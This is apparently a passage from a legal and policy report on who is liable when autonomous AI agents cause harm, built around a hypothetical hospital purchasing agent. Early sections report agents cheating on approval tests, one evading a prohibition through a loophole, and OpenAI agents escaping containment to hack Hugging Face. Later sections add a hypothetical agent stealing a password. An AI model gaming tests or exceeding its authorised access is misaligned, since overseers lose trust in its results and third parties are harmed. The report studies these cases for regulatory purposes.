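OpenAI used ExploitGym to find out whether an agent could exploit a particular weakness, but the software checked only whether the flag was correct. Such gaps between a requirement and its test are common in engineering and often harmless, because the thing being tested, such as a bridge, cannot change its behavior to pass. An agent may look for ways to pass without meeting the requirement if training has rewarded it for passing.

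Suppose an agent can properly solve a share s of the tasks in an approval test, and cheats undetected on a share c of the rest. Its score will be

score = s + (1 − s)c.

An agent that solves 60% of the tasks and cheats on half of the others scores 80%, the same as an agent that solves 80% without cheating. A regulator who sees only the score can't distinguish them, and running more of the same tests would only measure the score more precisely.

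Evaluators can check how an agent reached its answers, and AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results on capabilities. These reviews slow AISI down, and it expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve. A regulator could also keep some tests secret or vary them, which makes it harder for an agent to learn a shortcut for a particular test. But Gui's agents searched for answers even when the answers were no longer available, so secrecy would not remove the tendency to look for them.

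### Limits instead of a complete goal

If nobody can state the whole goal, the hospital can at least restrict what the agent can do. It might allow purchases only from approved suppliers and only up to £5,000 a month, which ordinary software can enforce. Such limits are probably the most dependable remedy available, but they don't prevent bad choices that fall within them, such as buying from Supplier A if it is on the approved list. The limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet but reached it through an internal service. The researchers who investigated the incident warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar ones as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

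Lawmakers could also prohibit particular outcomes, which are often easier to describe than good performance. "Never send patients' records to a supplier" is much clearer than "buy well". Explicit bans nearly eliminated cheating in most of the models Roth and colleagues tested. But someone has to anticipate each outcome, and the wording can leave loopholes. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the solution file and reasoned that this might be acceptable because the instruction did not mention running it.

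A written code of conduct covers more situations because it uses general principles, such as being honest with the user and stopping when a task can't be done properly. OpenAI's experiment with written rules suggests that training on a code can change behaviour a great deal. The code still has to cover conflicts between principles, for instance when saving money means abandoning a small supplier that depends on the hospital. Developers also need some way to score obedience to the code during training, and that score is again a stand-in for obedience itself. A model might learn to be honest only where it expects a grader to check, as the late version of o3 did to some extent.

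A duty to obey the law would give agents a much larger set of rules, which legislatures and courts have refined over centuries and no AI company wrote. It would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries, but not the gloves, because a hospital may lawfully make a bad deal. Legal rules also often depend on what is reasonable or what someone intended, and an agent that buys from several countries would have to work out whose rules apply. And a legal duty doesn't motivate an agent the way the threat of a fine motivates a company. One of OpenAI's agents described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then reminded itself of the goal.

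## Who is liable for harm under existing law, and which rules do the three features strain?

The threat of a fine or lawsuit can deter only the people and companies behind an AI agent, because the agent has no money and no court can punish it. How credible the threat is depends on what a victim or prosecutor would have to prove, which differs between negligence, responsibility for employees and legal agents, product liability, and crimes that require intent.

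### The wrong drug

Suppose an English hospital lets its AI purchasing agent buy medicines within a monthly budget without approval. In March the hospital's addiction clinic asks for naltrexone, a tablet that helps people stay off opioids, in place of naloxone, an injection that reverses an overdose. The agent saves a note: "The addiction clinic wants naltrexone, not naloxone." In May it condenses its notes to save space, and the line becomes "Order naltrexone, not naloxone." In June it restocks the emergency department with naltrexone instead of naloxone.

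That night a man arrives unconscious from an overdose. The naloxone runs out, and a nurse opens the new delivery and finds tablets, which an unconscious patient can't swallow. Staff send for naloxone from another hospital, but the delay leaves the man with a brain injury.

The emergency staff did everything right, and the mistake came from the AI agent. If a nurse had carelessly given the patient the wrong drug, his lawyers could sue the hospital over the nurse's mistake and barely mention AI.

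### Negligence

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that contract law and negligence can deal with most non-deliberate AI harms under English law. Its statement does not bind the courts, and few AI cases have reached them. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, said his team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be, according to the Law Gazette.

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in the supply chain. The hospital's contract with the integrator might state who pays, and how much, if the agent orders the wrong product. But the patient has no contract with the integrator or the developer, so he would have to sue them for negligence. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists four things he would have to prove: that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care,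 that this failure caused his injury, and that the injury was sufficiently foreseeable.

The hospital clearly owes its patients a duty of care, but the duty is less certain further up the supply chain. According to the Taskforce's analysis, the maker of a narrowly targeted product may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for staff to detect. This could apply to the integrator. The developer of the underlying model probably owes this patient no duty of care, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that any particular one may be hard to foresee.

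Mutability can help the patient here. The Taskforce thinks a company is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman finds this somewhat surprising, since a company might leave known faults alone to avoid liability, but the firm expects the pressure to fix them to be stronger. A court might find that the company owed a duty anyway, and failing to issue a safety update could then count as carelessness. Leaving faults unfixed would also make injuries, and therefore lawsuits, more likely.

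The difficulty of specifying goals matters most when the patient tries to prove that the hospital did not take reasonable care. The hospital told the agent to keep its departments supplied, but did not tell it never to replace an overdose antidote with a drug that has a similar name. A court would probably not blame the hospital for missing one rule among thousands, but it might well blame the hospital for letting an agent buy emergency drugs without a pharmacist checking the orders. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) says the court will often need to examine which AI the hospital tested and deployed, how it chose the model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. The hospital's tests in March would be weak evidence of care, because the agent's memory had changed by June.

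Opacity makes causation harder to prove. Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure, and nobody can read the answer from the model's weights. The Taskforce points out that experts can sometimes fill such gaps with experiments. An expert could give a copy of the agent the June order 1,000 times with the condensed note and 1,000 times with the original. Suppose it orders naltrexone in 400 runs with the condensed note and 20 with the original. If p₁ and p₀ are those two rates, and the condensed note never prevents a mistake, the chance that the condensing caused this mistake is

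(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40 = 95%.

A civil court normally requires a probability of causation above 50%, so p₁ has to be more than twice p₀. If the agent had ordered naltrexone in 300 runs with the condensed note and 200 with the original, the probability would be only 33%. The patient would then struggle to prove that condensing the note caused the order, even though it had raised the risk by half.

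This experiment requires the notes as they stood in June, and the agent may have rewritten them since. But if the integrator should have kept copies and didn't, the court may judge the patient's evidence generously and the integrator's critically. The Court of Appeal took this approach in *Keefe* (2010), where a crew member had lost his hearing and the ferry company had failed to measure the noise he worked in.

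Courts have also relaxed the "but for" test where scientific evidence cannot show who caused the harm. In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead a court to do something similar, but A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. The exception might therefore help the injured patient but probably not a hospital that only lost money.

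### When is an unpredictable act foreseeable?

According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers a developer or operator highly likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This exception might seem to excuse almost everyone, because the Taskforce also lists unpredictable outputs among AI's main characteristics.

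The exception is probably narrower than that. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The explosion that followed was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords still held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. The patient likewise needs to show that someone should have foreseen an unsupervised agent ordering the wrong medicine, even if nobody foresaw a note losing three words. Published experiments on how agents misuse their memories make that easier to show.

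A defendant might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as a criminal's decision to misuse a kitchen knife usually does. The Taskforce instead compares an autonomous AI to a child. Mandagere explains that a child's act usually does not break the chain, even if it was deliberate.

Lawyers disagree about how greater autonomy affects liability. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets the statement to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people. A&O Shearman emphasises a different passage, in which the Taskforce acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) develops. Both effects seem real, because greater autonomy leaves the user with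 less control, which makes the developer a more natural defendant, but also makes particular acts harder to foresee. Interface wants responsibility to shift to developers as autonomy rises, partly because an agent's unpredictability makes it hard to show that anyone could have prevented the harm.

Many scholars go further and argue that opacity and unpredictability make existing liability rules inadequate. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) calls this view "technological exceptionalism". These scholars seem to overstate the problem, at least in this patient's case, because the agent's notes are in plain language and an expert can rerun the order.

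In a negligence claim, the hospital is the likely defendant, and the hardest part for the patient is proving that it was careless. If the hospital followed professional guidance, tested the agent thoroughly and checked a sample of orders every week, a court could decide that it had taken reasonable care, and the patient might get nothing. Lavy acknowledges that people raised this "liability gap" during the consultation. He considers the separate gap over proving causation more theoretical than real, because courts have found ways to handle difficult cases before.

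### Responsibility for employees and agents

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer took every care. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a legal wrong closely connected with the job. If a human buyer had carelessly ordered naltrexone, the hospital would have had to pay.

The same order from an AI agent doesn't create this liability. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, one party can be liable for another in this way only if the other is a legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system isn't a legal person. None of the three proposed features causes this problem, since even a fully transparent agent with frozen memory and perfect instructions would lack legal personhood.

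The law of agency has the same limit. In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and the agent's authorised acts bind the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, but a business can't easily avoid responsibility for what its software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Taskforce similarly expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents it as speaking with the company's authority.

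The patient has a better option, because a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is "non-delegable", meaning that the hospital stays responsible for the work even if it gives it to someone else. The Taskforce uses the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a company. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

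The hospital would again be the defendant. The patient's claim is weakest on whether the duty covers purchasing. In the Taskforce's example, diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for. Stocking an emergency department with antidotes arguably is too, whereas buying printer paper is not. English courts have also usually required proof that whoever did the delegated work was careless. An AI agent can't be careless in the legal sense, so the patient might still have to prove that the integrator was at fault.

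### Product liability in England

In a product liability claim under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the patient would have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Taskforce thinks the Act generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product. If the agent's software ran a robotic medicine cabinet, the patient could sue the cabinet's manufacturer. But the purchasing agent is only software, so his claim would probably fail on the definition of a product before anyone considered opacity or mutability. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act, including its treatment of software.

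### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that obstacle by treating software as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If the same accident happened at a hospital in Croatia, with an agent that the integrator released in January 2027, the patient could sue the integrator as the manufacturer. He would still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove.

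A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the directive's recitals (explanatory passages that guide its interpretation) add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the behaviour is therefore a much weaker defence than it is in negligence.

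The difficulty of specifying goals still matters, because the directive concerns a product's safety, not how well it does its job. An agent that buys expensive gloves may perform poorly without being defective. The integrator could also argue that the agent was safe and the hospital's instructions were poor. But courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a warning in the manual can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

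The directive has two main remedies for opacity. First, once the patient has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The order can require the integrator to compile new documents from its records. If the integrator refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

Second, the patient may still face excessive difficulty in proving his case after disclosure because the technology is so complex. The recitals give the example of having to explain an AI system's inner workings. The court must then presume a defect, a causal link or both, if he shows that they are likely. The integrator can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

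How much this helps will depend on how courts interpret "likely". According to the recitals, national courts often demand a high degree of probability, so the lower standard could make a large difference in those courts. It may change less in countries where claimants already have to show only that something is more likely than not. A Brussels business organisation wants the European Commission to clarify the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*.

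The patient could also benefit from a presumption if the agent lacked logs that safety law required. But the AI Act's logging requirements apply to high-risk systems, and the purchasing agent probably isn't one. A system's category under safety law can therefore affect how easily a victim proves a liability claim.

Opacity can still help the manufacturer. An integrator can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge would not have revealed the defect while the integrator controlled the product. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence would probably fail here, because an expert can find the faulty note by reading it, and researchers had already published evidence that memory can make agents less safe. The defence would be a more serious obstacle to a claim if the agent had made the same mistake for reasons hidden in the model's weights.

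### Who is liable when the product changes?

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. Under the revised directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control. For the purchasing agent, this would probably have the following results:

| What made the agent unsafe | Who would be liable under the directive |
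|---|---|
| An update from the integrator | The integrator |
| A defective new model, which the integrator agreed to use | The integrator and the developer |
| Notes that the agent condensed itself | Probably the integrator, whose software condensed them |
| A major redesign by the hospital, without the integrator's agreement | Possibly the hospital, as the new manufacturer |
| The hospital's failure to install a safety update | Probably not the integrator |

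The third row is the patient's case. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms within the manufacturer's control as a possible source of later defects. Saved notes may not count as machine learning, but that may not matter, because the integrator supplied the software that condensed them.

The fourth row depends on whether the hospital's change is a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no other test, a change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it in the original risk assessment and it adds to or alters the product's dangers. Connecting another glove catalogue probably wouldn't qualify, but letting the agent choose patients' doses probably would.

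The directive's biggest limitation for AI agents is the kind of damage it covers. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The brain injury qualifies. If a pharmacist had spotted the mistake and the hospital had only lost the money it spent on naltrexone, the hospital couldn't claim, and neither could an individual with a purely financial loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a report that OpenAI's agent Operator misspent a user's money without authorisation. An agent's most likely mistakes may often cause only financial loss, and victims would then have to rely on contract or other national law.

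### When do the new rules apply?

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market, or first put to use, from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. The recitals treat a product as newly released when continuous learning substantially modifies it. An agent sold in November 2026 might therefore move to the new rules while in use, and a court would have to decide on which day the changes to its memory became substantial.

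EU countries must also pass their own laws to implement the directive, and several look likely to be late. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025 and Croatia in June 2026. Austria published a draft only in October, and Bulgaria had not sent its draft to parliament by 27 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Earlier in the year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a patient in Belfast could eventually have a claim that a patient in London lacks.

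The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A claim that the Croatian hospital was careless therefore still depends on national rules of proof.

Vos (2026), who chairs the Taskforce, argues in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that the revised directive will cause confusion about when an online AI service counts as a product. Vos also wants businesses to choose legal systems that offer certainty, and the Taskforce exists to promote English law, so the comparison is not neutral. But the concern seems reasonable, since many agents are delivered as online services. Austria's draft addresses it by expressly covering software used through the cloud.

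In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts are unsure whether AI models count as products, according to the campaign group Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). Vos adds that American courts have reached conflicting decisions on whether constitutional protection for free speech shields AI companies from claims.

### Crimes that require intent

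For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. No crime of intent fits the overdose case, because nobody meant to leave the patient without naloxone.

Some offences don't require intent. If the patient had died, English prosecutors could have considered corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross failure in how the hospital's senior managers organised its work. It would be hardest to prove that the failure was gross, particularly if the hospital had tested the agent. Health and safety law has a lower threshold. An employer can commit an offence by exposing the public to a risk that it could reasonably have prevented. The hospital is the likely defendant in both cases.

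Suppose instead that the agent notices the shortage, finds another hospital's password in an old e-mail, and uses it to redirect that hospital's naloxone. A human buyer who did this would probably have committed a computer crime. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. But the purchasing manager only asked for naloxone and knew nothing about the password, and the integrator and the developer didn't know about the order.

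Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Trump administration argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules, so a gap in those laws would weaken its approach. The problem is more than theoretical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

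The difficulty of specifying goals causes most of this strain. If the manager had told the agent to steal the password, a prosecutor could prove intent from the instruction. But when an agent chooses a criminal method for a lawful goal, no person may have intended the crime. Opacity matters less. The law places duties on persons, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so. Even a perfect record of the agent's reasoning therefore wouldn't identify a guilty defendant.

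With simpler software, courts can sometimes use the programmer's state of mind instead. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. That made sense because the program always did what its code determined. The same approach would work poorly for the purchasing agent, because nobody programmed it to use stolen passwords and its memory may have changed since anyone last examined it.

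Weil's warning is more convincing for crimes of intent than for compensation. The hospital that lost its naloxone could still sue in negligence and argue that the integrator should have stopped the agent from using other people's passwords. But some civil claims depend on a state of mind. According to Freshfields, a company is liable in deceit for a chatbot's false statement only if the company intended the falsehood or was reckless about the truth, and intended someone to believe the statement.

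In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should use objective standards rather than look for a mental state in the machine. A court could treat an AI system as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or could ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. In some cases a court could impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The people and companies behind the system would be responsible. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human worker with an AI.

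In the case of the stolen password, a court would ask what a careful integrator would have done. A careful integrator would probably have restricted the agent to its own accounts, so the actual integrator could be liable without knowing about the theft. Some bills in Congress take a similar approach.

Objective standards suit compensation and fines better than imprisonment. Criminal law usually reserves its harshest penalties for people who chose to do wrong, and it would be unfair to jail a manager for hacking when they had only failed to restrict an agent's passwords. A legislature could avoid this by creating a lesser offence of failing to take reasonable precautions, as health and safety law already does. It would still have to decide whether the developer, the integrator or the hospital was responsible for taking them.

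## Which laws and bills already single out autonomous systems, and how do they word it?

Several legislatures have begun to decide who must take those precautions, but few have defined a class of highly autonomous systems to do so. Lawmakers often cite autonomy as their reason for acting but define the systems they cover in some other way.

### Acting without review

Laws about software that acts alone are older than modern AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it. An American hospital therefore usually can't cancel an order placed by its purchasing software just because nobody there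 read it.

That definition also covers the hospital's old 500-box program. This does little harm, because it makes sense for the contract to bind the hospital in both cases.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024. The model law covers computer systems that can act without a person having to review the action or step in. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes the action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. Under another rule, a supplier that receives an order for 10 million gloves from a small hospital's agent, for example, can't rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that. A court could apply this rule without finding out why the agent placed the order. The model law has no force until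 a country enacts it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand that a human review the decision. Article 22 would cover an agent that rejects a nurse's job application on its own, but not one that orders gloves.

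The word "solely" is the obvious weakness, since an employer could avoid the rule by having a manager click "approve" on every rejection. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The UK rewrote its version in 2025 so that the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". This test is probably the closest thing in current law to a threshold for autonomy, although it applies only to decisions about people.

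### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act does not define an AI agent, but agents fit its broad definition of an AI system, and the European Commission's guidelines support that reading. Fitting the definition brings few duties by itself, and the heavier ones depend on what people use the agent for, which product it is part of, or which model it runs on.

The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. It exempts a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task in one of these areas, unless the system profiles people. An agent that files job applications by department might qualify for the exemption, but an agent that ranks the applicants would not. The exemption depends on how much the system influences a decision rather than on how autonomous it is, so an agent that only recommends whom to hire can be high-risk even if a manager makes every final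 choice.

A single instruction can make an agent high-risk. Under the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the manager of a Croatian hospital tells its AI purchasing agent to read and rank nurses' job applications, the hospital could become responsible for the agent's technical documentation and conformity assessment.

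These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, the rejected nurse would have to rely on older laws such as the GDPR.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of these models must document them and give integrators the information they need to build products. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can place a model below that threshold in this category, based on criteria that include the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use.

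Autonomy can therefore help decide whether a model belongs to a regulated class. But integrators often choose the tools a model can use, and an integrator could give a small, cheap model control of a hospital's bank account. The Commission would have little reason to designate that model, even though the finished agent could do serious damage.

The Act also refers to autonomy, opacity and change after deployment in the duties for high-risk systems. Human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Operators must be able to interpret a system's output, and providers must limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

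### Senator Warner's registered agents

American bills come closer to regulating agents by name. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the AI AGENT Act from other recent bills because the Act would create a framework specifically for AI agents. Its main purpose is to promote competition by letting people appoint an agent to shop, post and manage their settings on large online platforms, which would have to give the agent access on fair terms.

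The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, defines a "custodial user agent" as "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The agent must do so in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

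The draft bill's definition does not mention autonomy, although a summary sheet from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, describes an AI agent as making decisions "with minimal human oversight". The bill's history may explain the omission. According to DLA Piper, it builds on a similar scheme that Warner first proposed in 2019, before companies sold agents based on large language models.

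An American hospital's agent that bought gloves from an online marketplace with 60 million customers could be a custodial user agent, whether or not the manager approved each order. The 500-box program might be one too. An agent that bought the same gloves from a small wholesaler's website would not qualify, even if it could spend £2 million a month without approval. The definition would therefore be a poor way to identify highly autonomous systems, though it may suit a law about access to platforms.

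The bill also makes good behaviour part of its definition of a custodial user agent. An agent that hides what it is doing, or goes beyond what the user authorised, arguably no longer meets that definition, so the bill's duties would not apply to it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, points out that the bill also does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as if it were the user. Such an agent would not need the special interface that providers must register to use.

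The duties are more useful for the problem of goal specification. An agent may not act in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". This could fill gaps in a user's instructions, much as sales law fills gaps in a contract. For example, an agent that bought the cheapest gloves could violate this duty if most of them tore, even if the user had not mentioned quality.

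The draft treats opacity and change after deployment more lightly. Agents must keep real-time records of their actions, which would show what an agent bought but not necessarily why. Independent bodies could certify agents and would have to reassess them periodically, but the registration rules do not require a provider to register again after it replaces an agent's model.

The draft places these duties on the agent, which can't pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. A single bad purchase might therefore have no consequence for a provider that had taken reasonable measures. A failure that affected many users could be expensive, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, would count each affected user as a separate violation. At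 the 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation, a faulty update that affected 10,000 users could in theory cost the provider about $531 million.

The bill also doesn't settle who bears the user's loss. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user could complain to the FTC, but the bill leaves open whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should pay. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

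### Computer crime by agents

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The bill would hold both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It addresses the difficulty of proving intent, which the law professor Paul Ohm had raised at a Senate hearing the day before (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

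A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the most detailed account of the two liability tests. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

Roll Call describes the test for operators differently, reporting that the plan Hawley outlined before the announcement would make users liable for "reckless" deployment. A prosecutor can prove recklessness by showing that someone ignored a serious risk, which is usually easier than proving that they knew what would happen.

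The manager whose purchasing agent stole another hospital's password would not be liable under a test of knowledge, because she had asked only for naloxone. She might be liable under a test of recklessness if she had ignored warnings that the agent used other people's accounts.

The developer's position would be weaker, because leading models are now so good at hacking that their developers could rarely deny knowing about this ability. The case would then depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, which is close to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

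According to 葉, Murphy said that executives could face jail if their companies' products caused damage. Jail terms would be hard to justify if "should have known" is enough for a conviction, since an objective standard like this suits fines better than prison.

### AI as a product

Two other proposals would help victims sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would classify AI systems as products. In a press release from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI systems to a toy car that breaks and injures a child.

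The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* begins with a finding that AI shifts decisions away from people, "often without direct human oversight". Its definition, like the one in Warner's bill, does not require that lack of oversight. It covers software that makes or helps make predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions "for a given set of human- or machine-defined objectives". The software may use machine learning, symbolic rules or other computational methods, "whether dynamic or static", so the definition probably covers the 500-box program.

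The bill's phrases about objectives and methods correspond to two features of the proposed category, but they make both irrelevant to whether a system is covered. A system counts whether a person or a machine set its objectives, and whether or not its methods change. This wording avoids arguments about goal autonomy, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary software.

The bill addresses unpredictability by including "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product in its definition of "design". It addresses opacity by allowing a court to infer that a product was defective, without proof of a specific defect, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. The patient in the naloxone case could use this rule even if no expert could explain the agent's order.

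A developer would be strictly liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the defect must have existed when the developer sold or distributed the product. That requirement is easier to meet for the toy car than for the purchasing agent, which condensed its notes months after the sale. The patient would probably argue that the defect was the agent's original tendency to condense notes badly. The developer could not easily blame a later "substantial modification", because the bill limits that term to deliberate changes by a "deployer" (the operator), and the hospital made none.

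The bill defines "developer" to include anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system, so the patient could sue the integrator as well. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the hospital could have to pay in its place. Unlike the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the bill also covers financial loss, so a company could have a claim if its agent wasted its money.

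Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published in October 2026, targets agents more directly. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. This would help the patient most where a negligence claim would fail because everyone had been careful. The rule's reach would depend on whether he still had to prove that the agent was defective.

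Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, Roll Call reports. The argument is that developers can do more than strangers to prevent harm and can spread the cost through their prices. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that both the developer and the user shape a model's behaviour. If the developer always paid, a hospital, for example, would have less reason to check what its AI agent was ordering.

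None of these federal proposals is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, and most Republicans at the September hearing were closer to its position than to Hawley's.

### California removes an excuse

California has already made a much less ambitious change to its law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The reason, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), is that courts may struggle to apply rules about foreseeability and blame to AI.

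The statute solves only part of that problem. Its definition of AI closely resembles the EU's and includes systems with any level of autonomy, but courts will seldom need to decide exactly which systems it covers. A hospital cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that it was careful, that someone else was at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A defendant could therefore still win because the agent was unpredictable.

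### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law. Its definition of an AI system refers to varying levels of autonomy and adaptability, but its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. As in the EU, a purchasing agent would probably avoid these duties because purchasing is not one of the listed areas.

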